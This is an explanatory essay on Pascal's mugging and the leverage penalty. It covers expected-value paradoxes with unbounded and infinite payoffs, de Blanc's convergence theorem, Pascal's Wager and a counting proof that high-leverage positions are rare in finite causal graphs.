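# Leverage penalties on causal graphs, and what happens to expected value when payoffs become infinite

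## The stranger's offer and the question it raises about infinity

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger stops you and asks for five dollars. In return, he promises to use powers from outside our universe, which he says is a computer simulation, to save an unimaginable number of simulated people from death. You don't believe him. But the usual rule for choosing under uncertainty multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and the number of people is so large that even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems worth far more than five dollars. Most people think it would be absurd to pay, but it is hard to say which step of the calculation is wrong.

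One answer, called the leverage penalty, is that the more lives your choice would decide, the less likely it is that you are really in a position to decide them, because very few agents can ever determine the fate of vast numbers of others. The economist Robin Hanson had the idea, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, restated it in 2013 as a claim about causes and effects. The argument relies on counting, which is straightforward only when there are finitely many things to count. Yudkowsky left open what happens to the penalty in an infinite world.

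### From a threat to a promise

The problem came out of conversations Yudkowsky had in the summer of 2006 with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff. He found no answer that satisfied him, and on 19 October 2007 he put the problem to readers of the blog Overcoming Bias. In that post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too large to write out in digits, unless he is given five dollars. The name plays on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward outweighs any earthly loss. A person would dismiss the threat as ridiculous, but Yudkowsky worried that an artificial mind that applied the standard rules strictly would lack that check and might let such tiny chances override everything else in its calculations.

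Hanson replied in the comments on 21 October, according to the archived encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*. Other readers had proposed assigning a low prior probability to states of the world in which enormous numbers of people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have little to do with what "any random person claims to be able to effect". *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern.net, quotes and discusses this remark. On Hanson's version, a universe with enormous numbers of people can be likely, but the man in front of you is unlikely to control what happens to them.

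Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an academic version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. In it, a mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him extra happy days. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) also uses a promise, and calls the stranger a Matrix Lord, a being who runs our world as one simulation among many. In that post, Yudkowsky took up Hanson's suggestion, named it the leverage penalty and worked out some of its consequences. Hanson commented that the post had not misunderstood him, though he doubted he had thought much about the idea at the time.

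### The arithmetic of the offer

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a fair coin flip that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The flip's expected value is (0.5 × $6) − (0.5 × $4) = $1, so an agent who maximises expected value takes the bet.

Bostrom's mugger makes the same calculation with bigger numbers. His Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver on any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer's expected value is 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet, so Pascal pays. He loses his wallet because he committed to a probability before hearing the size of the promise and no longer lowers it. Earlier, when the mugger raised his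 offer to 20,000 livres, Pascal had sensibly lowered his estimate of ever seeing the money. Peter Baumann objected in *Analysis* that same year to fixing the probability first, but *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* criticizes him for giving little reason beyond calling it implausible.

A prior is the probability you give to a hypothesis before you see the evidence. If you draw a coin blind from a jar of a hundred, one of which has two heads, the prior that you hold the two-headed coin is 1 in 100. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The two-headed coin always lands heads and a normal one lands heads half the time, so each head you throw has a likelihood ratio of 2. After seven heads in a row, the ratios multiply to 128, and the odds rise from 1:99 to 128:99, a probability of about 56 per cent.

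We can't sample universes to set a prior for hypotheses about Matrix Lords, so Yudkowsky starts from a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. The complexity penalty halves the prior for every bit, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,048,576. Ordinary evidence can overcome a prior that low. Any exact sequence of 20 coin flips has the same probability beforehand, yet you believe in the sequence once you see it, because what you saw was more than a million times more probable if that sequence came up than if it did not.

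The complexity penalty is enough to answer a smaller offer. Suppose the stranger promises to save a googol lives, which is 10<sup>100</sup>. You can reply that a full description of him, including the laws of his universe and the state of mind that led to the offer, would take more than 332 bits. Its probability would then be less than 2<sup>−332</sup>, or about 10<sup>−100</sup>, so the expected value of the offer is about one life or less. But if he promises to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol, the same reply requires the description to be about a googol bits long. It can't need to be that long, because a few words are enough to specify the number.

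Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation makes the gap far wider:

- One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3<sup>27</sup> = 7,625,597,484,987.
- Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents, all of them 3s, that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

A tower of four 3s has more than three trillion digits. Yet a short program can compute 3↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis that mentions it need not be much more complex than one that mentions 27. The stranger can add an arrow using only a few more bits. This is why Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's figures are too small to show the real difficulty. A thousand quadrillion is 10<sup>18</sup>, and he is willing to put the chance that a random person is a Matrix Lord below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. The payoff has to grow roughly double-exponentially to outgrow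 an exponential penalty.

### The offer as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which events are nodes and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In the graph of the stranger's offer, the first node is your decision to hand over the five dollars or keep them. An arrow runs from it to the Matrix Lord's act, which in Yudkowsky's story is pressing a green button. From the button press, 3↑↑↑3 arrows run to the simulated lives, one for each life. A node's leverage is the number of other nodes, or life-centuries, whose fate it determines. A life-century is one hundred years of one being's experience. If the stranger is honest, your decision has a leverage of at least 3↑↑↑3, and hardly any other node in the graph has leverage close to that.

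A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle*, writing as another Matrix Lord, disputed the causal arrow from your decision to the button. The commenter argued that nobody holds the money in escrow, nobody more powerful can punish the stranger for cheating, and the stranger has no future business with you to protect. He will press the button or not as he pleases, so your five dollars make no predictable difference. Readers of the 2007 post had similarly argued that he might just as well kill the people if you pay.

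These are good reasons to think the arrow is probably missing, and they would settle the matter if the stakes were ordinary, but they don't when 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. The offer is worthless only if the chance that paying helps exactly balances the chance that it harms, and Yudkowsky points out that no mathematical rule requires this. A man who says he will save people has given you evidence, however weak, that favours saving over killing. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, even the slightest imbalance outweighs every other consideration. A reply that leaves the prior alone therefore works only if the balance is perfect. The leverage penalty instead assigns a low prior to your being the person at the top of such a graph.

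### One person, a great many years

Hanson's original argument is about people, and says that only a few among a multitude can hold the fate of the rest. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* asked what happens if there is no multitude. In the commenter's example, an apparently ordinary man goes on television and says he is an avatar of the Dark Lords of the Matrix. He will shut the simulation down in a few months, and then everyone who has sent him five dollars will get some large number of years of happiness, while everyone who hasn't will get as many years of pain. Each viewer has only their own future at stake. A viewer would have to estimate how likely it is that the world is a simulation, that its operators would make such a strange request, and that this man's request is the one they would make. The commenter argued that none of those probabilities is anywhere near as small as one divided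 by the number of years on offer.

The commenter had left 3↑↑↑3 out of the story because the simulators' computing power might be limited. But the commenter added in brackets that nobody can rule out, with the certainty needed for a number as large as 3↑↑↑3, a clever trick that would yield effectively infinite computing power or time. The commenter's example was Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which computation continues without any physical machine to run it.

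Yudkowsky answered the case of the lone viewer by counting causal nodes instead of people. The story may involve only one person, but it involves an enormous number of life-centuries, and causal nodes have to carry out every moment of thought and life in them. In the graph, the arrows that fanned out to separate people become a long chain, in which each century of your life leads to the next. The chain has as many nodes as the fan had, and your decision about the five dollars is still upstream of them all. If a node is unlikely to have that much leverage over other people's centuries, it is just as unlikely to have it over your own.

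A drawback of this move is that it treats your later years as places where you might have found yourself, just as you might have been someone else. Another commenter was not sure that this kind of reasoning applies to different times in one person's life, because Yudkowsky in 2013 remembered being Yudkowsky in 2012, but not the reverse.

He had no answer for the case of infinite computing power. "Infinity makes my calculations break down and cry, at least at the moment," he wrote. The post had already set infinite causal graphs aside in a parenthesis, suggesting that if problems arise only when infinity is involved, then perhaps the problem is with infinity. That is a fairly natural hunch, but it is hard to leave the matter there. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that scientists have repeatedly proposed that the universe is infinite, that logic alone does not rule this out, and that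 a theory of rational choice should not depend on the current state of cosmology.

### Very large, unbounded and infinite payoffs

People often say "infinite" when they mean one of several things, and the difference decides which tools still work.

A very large payoff, such as 3↑↑↑3 lives, is still finite. You can multiply it by a probability and get a definite answer, and the only problem is that the answer seems mad. When Pascal confesses to doubts about the mathematics of infinity, Bostrom's mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Such a payoff doesn't require magic either. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, bases its stakes on plausible facts about the long-term future of humanity.

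Payoffs are unbounded when each one is finite but there is no limit to how large they can be. Bostrom's Pascal values happy days this way. For him, 2,000 are twice as good as 1,000, and doubling the number always doubles the value, so the stranger can always offer more. Even without a stranger, an agent who tries to take every possible outcome into account has an endless list to add up. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference article on the forum where much of this discussion took place, cites a proof by de Blanc that for one broad class of such agents the expected value of any outcome is undefined. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a similar article on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, holds that the mugging is separate from the known paradoxes of infinity because it involves no infinite values. That reasoning is right for a single offer but incomplete for all the offers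 a stranger might make, which form an infinite list even though each payoff is finite.

An infinite payoff is a single outcome whose value exceeds every finite number, such as the heaven of Pascal's wager. The size of its probability doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero, because half of an infinite value is infinite, and so is a googolplexth of it. A penalty that divides the prior by a finite number therefore leaves the offer's expected value infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* applies this to competing gods. A god who offers only a finite reward for belief loses to any who offers an infinite one, which seems to rule out Kali and Odin. In 2007 Yudkowsky thought infinite stakes were in one respect the easier case, because rival gods with equally infinite rewards can be said to cancel out, whereas finite numbers almost never cancel exactly. Strictly,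 though, infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so there is no reason to set it to zero rather than any other number.

Endless computing power does not fit neatly into any of these cases. A computer that never stops would give a causal graph with infinitely many nodes. If all of those nodes are happy life-centuries that your five dollars would buy, the payoff is also infinite. But the graph can be infinite while your decision settles only ten life-centuries in it. The payoff is then finite, but you can no longer work out by counting how likely you are to be the one who decides.

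## How unbounded and infinite payoffs defeat expected value

The expected value calculation gives an absurd answer to an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, which is to pay. When payoffs have no upper limit, or when one of them is infinite, the calculation may give no answer. A coin game from the eighteenth century is a simple example of payoffs with no upper limit.

### A game worth more than any of its prizes

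In the St Petersburg game, you flip a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on flip n, you win 2<sup>n</sup> dollars: $2 for a head on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on flip n is 2<sup>−n</sup>, so every possible outcome adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

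The total grows past every finite number, so an agent who maximises expected money should pay any finite fee to play. Yet half of all games pay $2 and three quarters pay $4 or less. At a fee of $20, you would lose money 15 times out of 16.

Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with a die in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Montmort replied that such problems presented no difficulty, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he never did the calculation. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728 and suggested that money matters less the more of it you have. If its value grows only as the square root of the amount, the game is worth just under three coins. This solves the puzzle for money, but not if the prizes are 2<sup>n</sup> units of whatever the player values, however many dollars that takes. Those units could be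 centuries of happy life for other people, since the thousandth person saved seems to matter as much as the first.

Every prize is finite, so whatever the player wins will be less than the game's infinite expected value. The philosopher James Joyce finds it absurd that she prefers the game to every prize she could win, although she wants to play only for the prizes.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game because no bank has unlimited funds, so anyone who offers it must be lying. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out that if you give the bank even a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping its promise, the expected value of playing is still infinite, because a trillionth of an infinite sum is infinite. Doubting the offer therefore doesn't help unless you are certain that it is false.

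### Payoffs that outrun the prior

The St Petersburg game is a borderline case, because its payoffs grow exactly as fast as their chances shrink. The stranger can promise payoffs that grow much faster than their chances shrink. For example, you might give a prior of 2<sup>−n</sup> to the hypothesis that paying him would save 3↑↑n lives. The table compares what each outcome adds to the expected value.

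| n | Prior | St Petersburg payoff | Adds | Lives saved, 3↑↑n | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 27 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 7,625,597,484,987 | about 953 billion |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | a number with about 3.6 trillion digits | a number with about 3.6 trillion digits |

In the last row, dividing by 16 removes only a digit or two. After that, each new term makes everything before it negligible, so the answer always depends on the least likely hypothesis you have considered so far. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky writes that remote chances of affecting 3↑↑4 people would dominate all our decisions, if even remoter chances of affecting 3↑↑5 people didn't dominate them in turn.

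A prior of 2<sup>−n</sup> also penalizes the stranger more than the complexity penalty requires. It adds a whole bit of penalty for each new level of the tower, but you can specify a tower a thousand levels high in about ten bits by writing "1000". An obvious response is to make the penalty even harsher.

### De Blanc's theorem

A harsher complexity penalty does not help, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved two months after Yudkowsky's original post. His theorem needs neither a stranger nor up-arrows. It concerns any agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously, and it rests on four assumptions:

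- The environment is a function that returns a natural number for every natural number the agent puts in. The inputs stand for actions and the outputs for outcomes. The agent has tried only finitely many inputs.
- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far, and each of these has a probability above zero.
- The probabilities do not shrink too fast. If you number all possible programs, some computable function gives a positive floor under the probability of the hypothesis that program n expresses. A prior of 2<sup>−n</sup> meets this condition.
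- The agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a value, is unbounded, and a computer can find outcomes whose value is as large as you like, in either direction.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined because the sum does not converge. If the utility function is bounded, the sum always converges. So for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

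The proof uses hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities can shrink. For an untried input, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how much a program of a given size can do before it stops. No computable function can exceed B(n) for every n. If one did, you could write a program that works out its own number in the list, p, and uses the function to return a number larger than B(p). That is impossible, because B(p) is at least as large as anything program p returns for that input.

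The next step turns each record-holding program into a hypothesis about the world, in which every input the agent has already tried gives the same result as before and any other input leads to an outcome whose value is at least as large as the record. The conversion is mechanical, so a computer can calculate a floor under the probability of each hypothesis. A payoff of one divided by that floor is large enough to make up for the hypothesis's improbability. This threshold is a computable function, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, probability multiplied by value is at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. Replacing the prior of 2<sup>−n</sup> with 1/(3↑↑n) would not make the sum converge, because B would overtake that too.

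The 2007 theorem covers a single choice. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends it to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The expected utility of any plan is undefined if the agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, and either undefined or infinite if it is unbounded only upwards. Experience doesn't solve the problem, because the hypotheses that cause it predict everything the agent has seen so far with certainty, and evidence can only raise the probability of such hypotheses.

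The extended theorem assumes that the agent values only its own perceptions, an assumption de Blanc calls philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family rather than about their family. Without this assumption, the theorem would not apply to the agent, though its expected utilities might still fail to converge. He also mentions using a utility function that no computer can calculate, or excluding some computable environments. He suggests that the simplest approach may be to bound the utility function.

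A leverage penalty gives up a different assumption, the floor under the probabilities. Suppose you take each hypothesis's complexity penalty and divide it by the number of lives at stake. When you multiply by the number of lives to get the expected value, the division cancels out. All that remains is the complexity penalties, which add up to no more than one, so the sum converges. It follows from de Blanc's theorem that no computable function can put a positive floor under such a prior, because the payoffs it divides by grow too fast. Dividing by the number of lives would not be enough without the complexity penalty. Every term would then be the same size, and you would be back at 1 + 1 + 1 + …

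### Why prediction still works

The prior that makes expected value fail still works for making predictions. To predict whether a coin will land heads, an agent multiplies the probability each hypothesis gives to heads by the weight of that hypothesis, then adds up the results. Yudkowsky explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that this sum converges because every hypothesis must give heads a probability between 0 and 1.

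If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the hypotheses after the twentieth have a combined weight of 1 in 1,048,576. Whatever they say, they can't change a prediction by more than that, so you can ignore them and still be almost exactly right. You can't ignore them when calculating the expected number of lives. The twenty-first hypothesis has a weight of less than one in two million, but if it concerns 3↑↑21 lives, it adds more to the total than the first twenty together. An agent can therefore have sensible beliefs about everything it will ever see and still have no way to choose between actions.

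### Pascal's Wager and the arithmetic of infinity

Every payoff in these cases was finite. Pascal's Wager causes trouble with only one infinite payoff. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Hájek and Jackson present it as a choice between wagering for God, by believing or making a religious commitment, and not doing so. God exists with probability p greater than zero.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
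|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Don't wager | finite | finite | finite |

The top row comes to infinity whatever p is, so Pascal doesn't have to persuade you that God is likely. But this also means that a one-in-two chance of heaven and a one-in-a-trillion chance have the same expected value, so the calculation doesn't favour the better chance. Jackson and A. Rogers find this hard to accept. You should clearly take a 0.9 chance of an infinite good over a 0.1 chance of the same good. Hájek and Jackson write that probability ought to matter more than usual when the stakes are that high.

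The tie also undermines Pascal's conclusion. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is (1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × a finite amount), which is infinite, so tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright. Buying a ticket in a million-ticket lottery and wagering only if it wins would be just as good. Hájek argues that this may be true of anything you could do, since almost any course of action leaves some chance that you will end up wagering. If so, Pascal's premises don't require you to wager, and at most rule out options that leave no chance of it.

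The same difficulty arises if the stranger offers infinitely many happy life-centuries. Paying him has infinite expected value, but so does tossing a coin to decide. Walking away does too, if there is some chance that you will turn back and pay or that he will press the button anyway. A finite offer of 3↑↑↑3 lives is more coercive, because it gives a maximiser a definite reason to pay.

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between options with infinite expected value by choosing the one most likely to deliver the infinite good. This gives the sensible answer in all of these cases. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the rule lacks the foundations that support maximising expected utility, although later work by Paul Bartha tries to supply them.

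Another repair is to make heaven's value enormous but finite, or to use a number system in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. Either change removes the tie, but gives up Pascal's idea that "Unity added to infinity adds nothing to it", which suits a reward that nothing could improve. Adding one now always gives a larger number, so there is always a number larger than heaven's value. Jackson and Rogers would accept this because they find it much more plausible that a 0.9 chance beats a 0.1 chance than that salvation is the best thing possible.

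Infinite values also conflict with the continuity axiom, on which the standard theory rests. The axiom requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. Let A be heaven, with infinite value, B one dollar and C nothing. You prefer any gamble with a nonzero chance of heaven to the dollar, even if the chance is one in a googolplex, but you prefer the dollar if the chance is zero, so no gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. You could avoid this problem by setting the chance of heaven to zero, since zero times infinity counts as zero here, but that seems dogmatic for anything you consider possible.

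### Infinite gains against infinite losses

The problem is worse when an infinite loss is also possible. Suppose there is some chance that the stranger will create infinitely many happy lives if you pay, and some chance that he will create infinitely many miserable ones. The expected value of paying is then undefined, because it is the sum of a positive infinity and a negative infinity.

If a world contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones, its total value depends on the order in which you count them. Let each happy life be worth +1 and each miserable life −1. If you pair them one to one, the running total is zero after every pair. If you instead count two happy lives for each miserable one, the total rises without limit, and if you count two miserable lives for each happy one, it falls without limit. You count the same lives in all three cases, because you never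 run out of either kind.

Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that recent evidence in cosmology suggests our universe is probably infinite. An infinite universe of the kind cosmologists describe would contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Anything you do adds or removes only a finite amount, which leaves both infinite quantities unchanged. Anyone who judges actions by the total value of the world must then rank ending a famine and causing one equally, a result Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis. Even a nonzero chance that the universe is infinite leads to this result, because it puts the same infinite quantities into the expected value of every action. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, likewise conclude that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

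You can refuse Pascal's Wager by deciding that you don't value heaven infinitely, which Bostrom thinks is a plausible reply. But someone who holds that a world's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it can't reply this way. If infinitely many lives each have at least some fixed positive value, their total is infinite regardless of how anyone feels about it. The stranger's offer relies on the same addition, so a person moved by 3↑↑↑3 lives will find it difficult to dismiss infinitely many.

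### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

A common reply is that far-fetched possibilities come in opposite pairs, so you can ignore both. For example, the stranger might save 3↑↑↑3 people or might kill them. One of the first commenters on *Pascal’s Mugging* argued that typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause near-infinite suffering in the world outside our simulation, but nobody avoids typing it, because it might just as easily prevent suffering. Hájek and Jackson report a more recent version by the philosophers Hiller and Hansen, who argued that for every mugger there is a symmetric mugger who would give you a similar reward for turning the first one down.

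The symmetry is convincing for the keyboard, where nothing connects those letters with one result rather than the other, but the stranger has told you what he will do. Another commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others objected that the stranger claims not to be an ordinary person and has an obvious motive to lie. Those objections make his word much weaker evidence, but they don't make it worthless.

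With ordinary stakes, the chances of good and bad side effects only need to balance roughly. Helping someone across the road may change the weather years later and cause or prevent a hurricane. A difference of a trillionth of a trillionth between those two chances is too small to matter, because a hurricane does only so much damage. But suppose the stranger's promise concerns 3↑↑4 lives, and your probabilities for his saving them and for his killing them agree to a trillion decimal places before they differ. The difference multiplied by the number of lives still has more than 2.6 trillion digits. So the probabilities would have to balance exactly, as Yudkowsky argued. The difference might just as well favour refusing, in which case maximizing expected value would require you to give up everything you own to stop other people from paying.

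Yudkowsky makes a related argument about more ordinary influence in *Pascal's Muggle*. In one scene, a physicist has a theory which implies that our descendants could number a googolplex. She wonders whether her actions might be balanced, to about the googolth decimal place, between helping and hindering that future. Her colleague thinks they aren't, because only about a hundred billion people will have lived before humanity's future is settled, so her share of the influence over it can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion.

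An infinite gain and an infinite loss don't cancel either, because their sum is undefined. Under Schlesinger's rule, which makes probabilities matter again, two rival gods cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. If one is even slightly more likely, that god determines everything you do.

### The funnel

The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates the general difficulty with a graph. He considers an action, such as giving $7,000 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, and plots each possible outcome as a star. Less likely outcomes are further right. Good outcomes are above the middle line and bad ones are below it, and the better or worse an outcome is, the further it is from the line. The likely results, such as saving one or two children's lives, are on the left. Outcomes further right include the nets saving a future inventor or somehow starting a war. These are so improbable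 that, despite their importance, they hardly change the expected value.

The outcomes much further right include ones in which the nets save a visitor from another dimension, who goes on to rescue 10↑10↑10↑10 people or to kill that many. These outcomes are extremely unlikely, but the stakes are large enough to outweigh their improbability. The stars therefore spread further above and below the line, and the plot becomes funnel-shaped. As you include more outcomes, the expected value swings between enormous positive and enormous negative numbers and never settles. Kokotajlo calls this a funnel-shaped action profile, and thinks that every action has one if value is unbounded and no possibility gets a probability of zero.

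The picture shows why it doesn't help much to prove that the stranger's offer is a poor one. Kokotajlo thinks you can prove this, because a child saved by a mosquito net might grow up to discover how to reach other dimensions and rescue just as many people, and it isn't obvious that this is less likely than the stranger telling the truth. So the net charity may be the better use of five dollars. But its expected value is also undefined, as is that of every alternative.

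A natural compromise is to ignore every outcome below some small probability. This gives a definite total, but the most extreme remaining payoffs are right next to the cut-off, so the total depends mainly on where you put the cut-off. Including more outcomes doesn't bring you closer to a correct total, because no correct total exists.

One reader replied that the funnel need not be symmetrical. Actions with good ordinary effects might also have better outlandish ones, and most strange possibilities would presumably be neither very good nor very bad. Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but didn't think it solved the problem. Most new outcomes will change the total little, but occasionally one will far outweigh everything before it and may reverse the total's sign. With a lopsided funnel, the total could still keep swinging in this way, or it could grow without limit in one direction, as in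 the St Petersburg game. Decision theorists study a simple example of the swinging kind, the Pasadena game, and *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) argues that the value of humanity's future plausibly has the same defect.

Whether the plot is a funnel depends on the prior. If probability depends only on complexity, hypotheses about genies are enough to produce a funnel. Each program that eventually stops gives a hypothesis in which a genie creates as much value as the number the program returns. The payoffs of these hypotheses grow like the Busy Beaver numbers, and an agent might end up choosing its actions to please imaginary genies. A prior that also depended on the payoff could narrow the funnel. Kokotajlo considered the leverage penalty for this purpose but doubted that it would work, partly because he found it hard to think of an independent reason to penalise large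 opportunities to do good. Hanson's remark about who is likely to control the fate of a multitude suggests such a reason, which in a finite world is a counting argument.

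## How the leverage penalty follows from counting nodes in a finite graph

You can always make the stranger's offer worthless by assigning it a low enough probability. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected to choosing a probability for this reason. The commenter argued that you may revise a utility function if it recommends actions you don't want, since it is meant to reflect what you want, but a probability is meant to reflect how the world is, and an embarrassing calculation is no evidence about that. Yudkowsky had earlier had a similar worry about a different penalty. In *Pascal's Mugging*, he considered treating hypotheses as less likely the more computing time or memory they need, and called this "a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" It might imply that the galaxies are only lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

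Hanson's idea avoids this problem because it leaves large worlds as likely as before and lowers only the chance that you hold a special position in one. Another commenter thought this was just ordinary probability done correctly. Suppose an oracle tells you there is a 0.0000007 per cent chance that aliens will land next year and make a random person Overlord of Earth. Your own chance of becoming Overlord is only about 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, because the aliens would be choosing among about seven billion people. Similarly, if the stranger is telling the truth, there are at least 3↑↑↑3 people, and dividing by that number gives the leverage penalty.

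The aliens appoint only one Overlord. The same reasoning applies to the stranger's offer only if a world can contain just a few people who decide the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others.

### What counts as sole responsibility

Almost anyone can have some effect on a huge number of later people, so Yudkowsky limits the claim to people who are "solely responsible" for what happens. You are solely<sub>10</sub> responsible for an event if the causal chain behind it passes through no more than 10 people's decisions. At most 10 people can be solely<sub>10</sub> responsible for any one event.

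He limits what counts as a fate in the same way. A person's fate<sub>10</sub> is an outcome so important that at most 10 decisions of similar size could together determine how well their life goes, to within 50 per cent. This can happen to each person at most 10 times.

With 10 deciders on each of 10 occasions, at most 100 people can be solely responsible for any one person's fate. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent picked at random from all the agents in reality has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fates of X people. If X is a million, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. The choice of 10 is arbitrary, but a limit of 20 or 50 would make no practical difference when X is 3↑↑↑3.

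The limit has to cover every decision that helps settle the event, because a short causal chain doesn't make one person solely responsible for it. In an election with a million voters, each vote is one step away from the result. If only the length of the chain mattered, every voter would be solely responsible for the same result, but no voter is once you count all the decisions that produced it.

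### Counting the same lines twice

Yudkowsky says "we would surely agree" on the bound but doesn't prove it. The proof below is a reconstruction that uses double counting, a standard method.

In a finite graph with N nodes, an arrow runs from each node to every other node whose fate it determines. We assume that at most k nodes determine any one node's fate. A node's leverage is the number of arrows that leave it.

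1. Count the lines where they arrive. Each of the N nodes receives at most k lines, so there are at most kN lines in total.
2. Count the lines where they leave. This total is the sum of all the nodes' leverages. Since these are the same lines, the leverages add up to at most kN, and the average leverage is at most k.
3. Suppose that m nodes each have a leverage of X or more. At least mX lines leave those nodes, so mX can't be greater than kN. Dividing both sides by NX gives m/N ≤ k/X.

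The fraction of nodes with leverage X or more is therefore at most k/X, and so is the chance that a node picked at random has that much leverage. Setting k to 100 gives Yudkowsky's bound. A graph of a million nodes then has at most 100 million lines, so at most 10,000 nodes, or 1 per cent, can have a leverage of 10,000 or more. For the same reason, no more than a tenth of a population can earn at least ten times the average income.

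The stranger's offer comes close to this bound. Two nodes, your decision and the press of the button, determine what happens to each simulated person, so k is 2. The graph has 3↑↑↑3 + 2 nodes, and only those two have a leverage of 3↑↑↑3 or more. The fraction of nodes with that much leverage is therefore 2/(3↑↑↑3 + 2), slightly below the bound of 2/(3↑↑↑3).

The proof needs N to be finite because it compares a number of nodes with the total. Yudkowsky therefore claims the bound only for finite causal graphs.

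### What the bound does to the expected value

The average leverage is at most k, however large the graph is. If you don't know which graph you are in, the average over all the possible graphs is also at most k, as long as their probabilities add up to one. If k is 100, then before you learn anything about your position, you should expect to determine no more than 100 fates, no matter how many arrows the stranger adds.

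This removes the runaway growth, but it isn't quite enough to justify refusing the stranger. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, you give his offer a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. The stranger points out that you would then save one life on average for five dollars, which is a good bargain. You ask if he would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny, and he agrees. You give this a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, which again comes to one life on average, so you hand over the penny.

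The dialogue leaves out the complexity penalty, which applies to the whole graph and not to your position in it. A world where a Matrix Lord saves lives for pennies takes many bits to describe, so you would expect to save far less than one life by paying him.

One commenter wondered if a separate leverage penalty was necessary. The probabilities of all possible population sizes must add up to one. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a population of exactly N can't have a probability of 1/N or more for every large N. The commenter hoped this would make 3↑↑↑3 people unlikely enough. But some large values of N can still have a probability of 1/N or more, and under a complexity prior 3↑↑↑3 is one of them, because its description is so short.

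### Why influence alone is not rare

In a row of N nodes where each node affects every node after it, the first affects N − 1 others, the next affects N − 2, and the last affects none. The total is N(N − 1)/2, so the average node affects (N − 1)/2 others. In a row of 1,000,001 nodes, the average is 500,000, and 99.9 per cent of the nodes affect at least 1,000 others. If any influence at all counted as leverage, most nodes would have a lot of it, and there would be no reason for a penalty.

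The bound doesn't cover this kind of influence because too many lines lead to the later nodes. A million nodes affect the last one. If you count a fate as settled only when at most 100 nodes affect it, then only the 2nd to the 101st nodes have settled fates, so no node in the row has a leverage above 100.

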